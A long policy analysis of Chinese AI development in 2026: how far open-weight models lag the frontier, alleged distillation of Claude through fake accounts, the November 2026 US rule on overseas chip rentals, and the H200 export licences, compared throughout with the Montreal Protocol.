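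Including DeepSeek, seven companies can train a large general-purpose model. The phone maker Xiaomi may be an eighth, since ThePrint reports that Anthropic named it among the Chinese laboratories that had copied Claude. Fewer have shown they are close to the frontier. Outside evaluators have placed models from Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek within about eight months of the leading American ones. Alibaba's models are probably as close, and ByteDance's may be too.

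These companies are not fully independent of one another. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax, and Tencent led DeepSeek's latest funding round. A regulator in Beijing would find seven or eight developers with overlapping owners much easier to supervise than the 37 enterprises in the plan to close CFC production.

They also share a small supply of chips. Since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Chinese share covers only chips inside the country, so it excludes those that Moonshot and others rent abroad.

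### How far behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time, as CAISI did for DeepSeek, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

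The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. If K3.1 Pro were still the best open-weight model on 1 July 2027, the lag would be ten months. Lags at release are easier to compare. Raschka puts them at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies have replaced Meta as the leading open-weight developers, but the lag at release is about what it was in 2024.

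Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a general index and averages the lag since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Two studies cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch.

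| Source | Subject | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Raschka | General ability, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
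| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Some of the difference comes from the dates. Epoch published its cybersecurity figure in October, before K3.1 Pro came out, when GLM-5.3 was about two months old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, say the lag is counted back from October. If so, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind when Z.AI released it, which is within AISI's range.

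That is still about twice K3.1 Pro's lag at release, so the lag probably depends on the subject as well. Hacking was also the weakest subject for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in CAISI's tests. The gap in cybersecurity seems to be closing, since AISI measured 6–10 months through most of 2025. The House committees argue that the old assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.AI's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That finding concerns one difficult skill, so it is compatible with a longer lag on Epoch's broader index.

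A lag in months does not show how much better the leading models are. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months gives

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

A leading closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model. Mozilla estimates that the task length open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. These trends are a weak basis for a forecast, because the open-weight trend depends on Chinese developers keeping their access to chips and to American models' answers.

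All of these figures compare models that the public can use, and companies finish models before they release them. As a rough formula:

true lag = public lag + time the American developer held its model back − time the Chinese developer did

Suppose the public lag is three months, the American developer had its model for three months before release, and the Chinese developer had its own for one month. The true lag is then five months. These numbers are invented, but American developers probably do hold their models back for longer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while a start-up that needs customers and investors has good reason to release a strong model at once. Moonshot put K3 online on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July.

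If American developers paused, the true lag would determine how long Chinese developers needed to catch up.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning steps are more useful for training than bare results, which is one reason OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling a model without permission, because they can acquire a capability in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

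Anthropic's accusations have grown quickly. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covered December 2025 to August 2026. By then the total was nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic tied more than 23 million to Moonshot. OpenAI separately accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

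Even 151 million answers, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, come to 151 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. So distillation cannot replace ordinary training. It is more useful in the last stages, where a developer teaches a model to reason, write code or act as an agent, and where a much smaller number of good examples can make a large difference.

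The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not reply to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. In 2025, DeepSeek denied that it had deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but accepted that its web data contained some. The fullest Chinese reply comes from Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the AI company SenseTime, whom Chen and Zhang interviewed for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). He calls distillation an industry-wide technique and thinks Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" that others could climb.

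Tian is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the accusation that companies used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and holds most of the evidence, so outsiders cannot easily check which company was behind an account. The best support for the accusation comes from the Chinese side, where a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November 2026 that American safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Those safeguards could hardly have slowed Moonshot unless it relied on distillation.

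Two people told Reuters that Z.AI had missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of them blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said new American limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027. The sources are anonymous, and developers often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. But their accounts are evidence against the pessimism of *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). American companies may not be able to stop distillation, but they can apparently slow it, at least until their competitors find another model to copy.

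The House committees say that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, which is a large advantage in such a fast-moving industry, but the company would still be less than a year behind without it.

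### Customers abroad

Publishing a model's weights lets a company with few chips reach users it could not serve itself, because they can run the model on their own machines. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that this makes practical sense for Moonshot, which has to compete with larger American companies. But a user who runs a copy may never pay the developer.

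American companies have adopted Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China spent seven months investigating why, and their Republican chairmen published the results in November 2026. They found that both start-ups and large companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has approved 25 families of Chinese models. The committees also cited Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

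The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. They see a deliberate strategy and point out that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building American open-weight alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

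The three companies show that adoption is real, but not how widespread it is. The committees admit that much of it is hard to track, partly because it doesn't appear in spending figures. Their evidence of dependence is also limited. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model could take six months, but the estimate covered a single model built into a larger system. The best Chinese models also aren't always much cheaper. Willison cites an average cost of $0.94 per task for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

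A ban on Chinese models would be a weaker threat than the Montreal Protocol's ban on refrigerators, which would have cost Chinese exporters sales. Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the developers whose models they use, so those developers would lose no revenue from either company, while both companies would have to pay to switch. A ban would do more harm to a developer that charges foreign customers for access, as Moonshot does. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If those agreements bring in money, the developers will have more to lose from a ban.

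## The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power

American law stops Chinese developers from importing certain Nvidia chips, but until November 2026 it let them rent the same chips abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November largely ends this. Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule makes American chips harder for China to get, but it lists no steps that China or its developers could take to regain access.

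### The controls since 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The first version covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia could keep selling by slowing the links, as it did with the H800. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024 the bureau added 140 companies and organisations to its Entity List, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing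 to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed one control, agreeing to consider licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 case by case.

None of these measures stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power. The bureau had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. Alibaba and ByteDance used this freedom to train models in data centres that foreign companies owned, as Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reported. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that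 rented foreign computing power makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the demand goes to South-East Asia.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access itself (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026)). The November rule works without that power by controlling the export of chips and making the need for a licence depend on who will use them after they arrive. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are never exported. The House bill is partly meant to cover computing power in American data centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

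### What the rule requires

The main control depends on who the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, including Hong Kong. The control also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. Because the parent's location is enough, Alibaba could not avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

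The volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or several "linked" ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources and work as a unit.

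The rule requires chip exporters and data centre operators to investigate who owns their customers. An operator that installs its chips for other customers needs a licence when it later rents them to a Chinese company.

A second control now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the bureau sees a higher risk there that someone will divert them. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this control if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

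The two controls overlap, as some invented examples show.

| Data centre | What it rents to Chinese companies | New licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 H100 chips | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 1,000 H100 chips | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 1,000 H100 chips, for product recommendations | No |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Nothing | Yes, because of the location |
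| American-owned, in Malaysia | Nothing | No, with monthly reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 1,000 H100 chips | Yes, because of the customer |

The third example reflects an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba can therefore still rent large numbers of chips to run their recommender systems, but not to train language models.

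Data centres already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs to keep buying new chips. Its legal basis is less certain, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier rentals contestable.

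The bureau issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments, citing a 2018 export control law (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change. Congress may also go further, as lawmakers want to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

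### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, without the shortcut for sparse data, which the export rules do not count.

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, and an H800 has about the same TPP as an H100. That cluster would have totaled about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold.

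A developer could still train a model like V3 on 760 chips, but it would take longer. V3 needed 2,788,000 chip-hours:

2,788,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,670 hours, or about 153 days

DeepSeek's own cluster needed about 57 days to train V3. V4-Pro, which took roughly three times as much computation as V3, would need about 15 months on the smaller cluster if the chips ran equally efficiently. Leading models are months apart, so few developers would wait that long. But the further training that turned V3 into R1 used only 512 chips, so a Chinese developer could still improve an existing model in this way using computing power rented without a licence.

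The threshold is set in computing power rather than number of chips, so newer chips don't raise it. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

Spreading work over several sites would help only with some tasks. Chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, and connecting two data centres for this purpose would probably make them "linked". Separate experiments, or copies of a finished model answering users' questions, need no such connection, so a developer could in principle rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites for those tasks. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together, so either could change.

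### The early effects

Moonshot has the most to lose of the Chinese developers whose plans are known. It usually releases a major model about every six months. The Business Times reports that, according to people familiar with the company who spoke to Reuters, Moonshot expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

A longer interval between models matters because a developer's newest model falls further behind until the next one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders at release. If Moonshot's future models start equally close, a model replaced after six months would be about eight months behind by then, and one replaced after 12 months would be about 14 months behind. Other Chinese developers could release a better model in the meantime, but many of them face the same shortage.

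The rule had been in force for only a few days when most of the other reports appeared, and existing services still had until February. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and its development would slow. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to return to its earlier pace in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes such delays to the American controls. That is plausible, but both companies were short of advanced chips long before the rule, so it can't explain all of their problems.

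The same caution applies to blaming the rule for the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5, because safeguards against distillation had already contributed to it. Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of 2026, so the rule can better explain a further delay into 2027.

Ronit Jain, who runs the New York start-up Liquid Compute, says that data centre operators in Asia who had counted on Tencent and other Chinese companies are now trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that his company's index of the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

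The fall in price is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Prices were already falling in October, before the bureau's announcement, and were still 58% higher than a year earlier. Jain is also building an exchange for computing capacity, so he benefits from attention to its price. If American companies take up the capacity, the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese developers to their competitors, which would widen the gap between them.

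The cost to South-East Asia could be large. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Garcia Herrero estimates that at least 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. Banks in the region have made almost a third of the large shared loans that paid for its data centres.

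The countries that had to restrict trade under the ozone treaty had agreed to do so and had a say in the terms, but Malaysia did not agree to the American rule and may lose investment by enforcing it. The bureau seems to expect some reluctance. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

### The case for denying China chips

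The bureau defends the rule mainly on military grounds, saying that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or support espionage and cyberattacks. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, also wants to protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

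An American lead could also help people who want common limits. A longer lead would allow a longer American pause and give American negotiators more time to reach an agreement before Chinese developers caught up and had less to gain from one.

Denying Chinese developers access to chips also gives the United States something to offer them. If they can rent as many Nvidia chips as they want in Malaysia, permission to buy the same chips is worth little to them. The Institute for Security and Technology describes renting as the easiest way around the chip controls. Blocking rentals makes American permission worth more, and the United States can decide later whether to grant it. Allowing sales now would be hard to reverse, because a chip that has reached China will keep working whatever its owner does.

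This seems to me the strongest case for the rule, but it depends on a willingness to trade away access to chips, which the rule's supporters have not expressed. Moolenaar says the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale". CSIS describes the first aim of the earlier controls as choking off China's access to advanced AI computing, and does not mention exchanging that access for anything. Withholding chips can keep China behind without a trade, but it gives the United States bargaining power only if the United States is prepared to allow China some of them.

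### The case against

The usual objection is that China will build its own chips sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as American controls tightened. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own chip factories, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, and has set up a company to copy foreign chipmaking tools. Alibaba now says it will train its next model on chips made in China. Every developer that switches to Chinese chips gives their makers revenue and helps improve their software.

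Nvidia makes a commercial version of the argument. It told Wccftech that the controls had given up the world's second-largest market to foreign competitors (*NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*). Nvidia wants those sales, but it is right that Chinese companies may buy from Huawei if they cannot buy its chips.

The Chinese government wants domestic chips even where American ones are available, and it has banned foreign AI chips from data centres that it funds. Easing the controls would therefore probably slow the switch to domestic chips more at private companies than at state-funded ones.

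Chinese chips are not ready to replace Nvidia's either. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55–75% below the H100. Matching one H100 would therefore take 2.2 to four of them, and matching the 760 at the threshold would take roughly 1,700 to 3,000. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC also has limited capacity, which it must divide between AI chips and chips for phones and cars. Sun expects the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install more powerful Nvidia chips.

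Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side. So far that has proved truer for chips than for models, since Chinese developers are still only months behind. If Sun is right, American chips will remain valuable to China for at least a couple of years, and the new rule has probably not destroyed that value by speeding up Huawei's progress. But their value will fall once Chinese chips are good enough and plentiful enough to train leading models. China's CFC industry is a precedent, having largely replaced imports by 1997.

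A more serious objection is that China has little reason to accept limits if it expects the United States to hold back its AI industry whatever China does. It would also have good reason to suspect that a proposed limit is another way of keeping it behind. China may also retaliate. It dominates the processing of rare earths, which foreign manufacturers need, and Sun thinks Beijing could use them to respond. The ozone treaty's members faced no such threat in 1990 when they shut non-members out of their trade in CFCs.

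### Conditional and unconditional restrictions

The treaty's trade ban ended for China when it joined. The November rule applies to companies because their headquarters or parent is in China. The bureau's summary of the rule and its list of changes mention no safety test, limit on training or other conduct that would let a Chinese developer regain access.

The bureau says it will consider licence applications case by case, so it could favour a data centre whose Chinese tenant had accepted some limit. But the applicant would be the data centre or its supplier, and a Chinese developer has no published standard that it could plan to meet.

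A company could escape the restriction by moving its headquarters and its parent company out of the listed countries, but it would then be leaving China rather than accepting a limit. It could also stay below 12,000,000 TPP. In that sense the rule already limits Chinese developers' computing power, but the limit isn't common to both countries, because American developers can rent as much as they can pay for.

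Barrett's condition for joining a treaty shows why this matters. T is the trade loss that a country avoids by joining, so it is the loss outside the agreement minus the loss inside it. In the earlier invented example, staying out cost a country 40 in lost trade. Under the ozone treaty, joining removed the whole loss:

T = 40 − 0 = 40

If the restriction stays in place whether or not the country joins, then

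T = 40 − 40 = 0

In that example the country gained 20 from its own restraint and 50 from the fund, against a cost of 100, so it needed T to be at least 30. Suppose the restriction causes a trade loss of 40, and the country thinks there is a probability p that the restriction will end if it joins. T is then 40p, so the country joins only if p is at least 75%. If the trade loss doubles to 80, p needs to be only 37.5%. If p is zero, the country won't join, however large the loss.

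This is why the arguments for and against denial can both be partly right. Tighter controls increase China's losses, and so what it could gain from an agreement that lifted them. But this gives China a reason to accept limits only if it believes that doing so would lead to relief. The November rule increased the losses without giving China any reason to think relief was more likely.

The difference is partly one of purpose. The treaty's members wanted China to join, because its future CFC production threatened the ozone layer that protected them too. American officials want to keep advanced computing power from a military rival, and a Chinese developer that accepted a safety limit would still be subject to Chinese law. For those officials, an automatic right to buy chips after signing an agreement would defeat the purpose of the rule.

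A narrower condition might still be compatible with that purpose. A data centre operator can cut off a tenant that breaks an agreement, while an exporter has no such control over a chip it has sold. The exemption for recommender systems also makes access depend on what the customer does with the chips, so operators will need some way to tell recommendations from model training. Checking that a training run stayed below an agreed size would be harder, but it would build on the same kind of supervision.

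## The H200 licences: chips offered to China and few bought

The November rule restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent. For most of 2026, Nvidia could also sell them the H200, one of its more powerful chips, with a US government licence, but few H200s reached mainland China. These sales are the closest thing to a test of whether chips would appeal to China as a reward for accepting limits on AI.

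### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. On 31 July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and they then discouraged companies from buying it.

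The H200 was a much better offer than the H20 because it does arithmetic more than six times as fast. It matches the H100's speed and has more memory. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers in China" if the United States received 25% of the sales (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips' performance and security (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

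The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan so that the US government could collect its 25% as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The detour was probably needed because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Beijing then delayed the purchases. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Financial Times, reports that every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The NDRC succeeded the State Planning Commission, which had opposed joining the Montreal Protocol. The first sizeable deliveries came only in August 2026, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips.

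On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She did not say why or for how long (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Three days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that he had seen "a paucity of orders" for it (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

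### Requests, approvals and deliveries

Licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the day before Bessent's remark suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips, although his phrase implies they did not. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) gives total requests and approvals, which include those for a comparable AMD chip. The other figures below come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies mostly on anonymous sources.

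| Stage | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to Chinese companies | over 3.4 million |
| The Commerce Department approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit, as of July | under 200,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | about 600,000 |
| Several large internet companies had each received by then | about 10,000 |

The sellers had reason to apply for more chips than they expected to sell, and their applications did not commit anyone to buy. But the approvals named particular buyers, including Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000).

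Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that comes to

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

or about 9% of the number approved. Some of these may be among the chips in Hong Kong. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told CNBC that the H200 shipments were "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

### Why so few chips entered China

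Prices are the best evidence that Chinese companies wanted more H200s. By the end of October unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. The combined list price of these cards exceeded $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from its licensed chips in the quarter. Companies willing to spend that much on weaker American chips would almost certainly have bought more H200s if Beijing had let them.

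Beijing seems to have limited purchases mainly to protect the market for Chinese chips. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that by the time Trump agreed to the sales, the Chinese government had already switched to encouraging domestic chips. In July officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. Regulators also steered buyers towards keeping most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which lacks enough electricity to run them.

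A closely related fear was that Washington would cut off supply again. It had restricted the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill to tighten control of chip exports (Roll Call (2026)), and in November Nvidia stopped shipping chips that the government had approved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. His remark gave a Chinese government worried about dependence a strong reason to refuse the chips.

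But fear of a cut-off gives companies little reason to buy less, because a company that expects a ban has a reason to stock up. It does give the Chinese government a reason to make sure that Huawei and other domestic chipmakers have enough customers to survive and improve, which helps explain Beijing's policy.

Chinese companies could also rent newer Nvidia chips abroad, which made the older H200 less attractive. Renting cannot have satisfied their demand, though, since the price of H200 servers tripled while renting was still legal. The rule closing off rentals might have shown how much they had reduced H200 sales, because companies that had been renting would have started asking for H200s. But Nvidia stopped shipping H200s two days before the rule took effect, so the effect on sales could not be measured.

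Chinese suspicions about the chips' security have some basis in public statements. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited calls in Congress for chips that can report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor" that would let outsiders control them. Sending H200s through the United States for a tariff and testing them in an American laboratory would not have reassured anyone in Beijing who suspected tampering. Yet Beijing let some H200s in to train models, among the most commercially sensitive work a developer does. Suspicion may have strengthened the case for Chinese chips, especially in government systems, but it was probably not decisive.

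### What the chips are worth to Chinese developers

Even 10,000 H200s would make a large difference to one developer. DeepSeek needed 2,788,000 chip-hours to train V3, on chips that do the relevant arithmetic about as fast as the H200. With 10,000 of them, the same run would take

2,788,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 279 hours, or about 12 days

instead of 57.

Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the chip had sold out by August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. At Garcia Herrero's rate of 2.2 to four Chinese chips for each H100, replacing the computing power of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would take about 1.3 to 2.4 million Chinese chips, and more if the work depends on the H200's extra memory.

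American opinions of Chinese chips vary with the speaker's interests. Bessent, whose government wants its controls to look effective, thinks China is probably "many years behind". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who was arguing for the right to sell there, called its Chinese competitors "giants". He said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. That fall reflects what the two governments allowed and is weak evidence of how good Huawei's chips are.

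James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. Nvidia probably won't regain its old position, but the prices and Beijing's exceptions show that foreign chips are still valuable for training.

The value of H200s to Beijing depends on how many it admits. The first chips fill a gap in training that Chinese chips cannot, while later ones would increasingly take customers from Huawei. If the reported ceiling of under 200,000 is accurate, Beijing probably thought the harm from admitting more would outweigh the benefit at roughly that point. An offer of three million chips would then be worth much less to Beijing than 15 times an offer of 200,000.

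### Supporters and opponents in Washington

Huang lobbied for the sales for months. He said conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" and that the United States should protect national security while exporting as much as it could. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the House bill and endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China (ArcaMax). Lutnick reportedly resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's more advanced chips (BNN Bloomberg, *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips*, 2026).

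The opponents came from both parties. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could freely buy chips as good as Nvidia's. He also feared that buyers would pass them to the Chinese military. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said the Commerce Department seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny".

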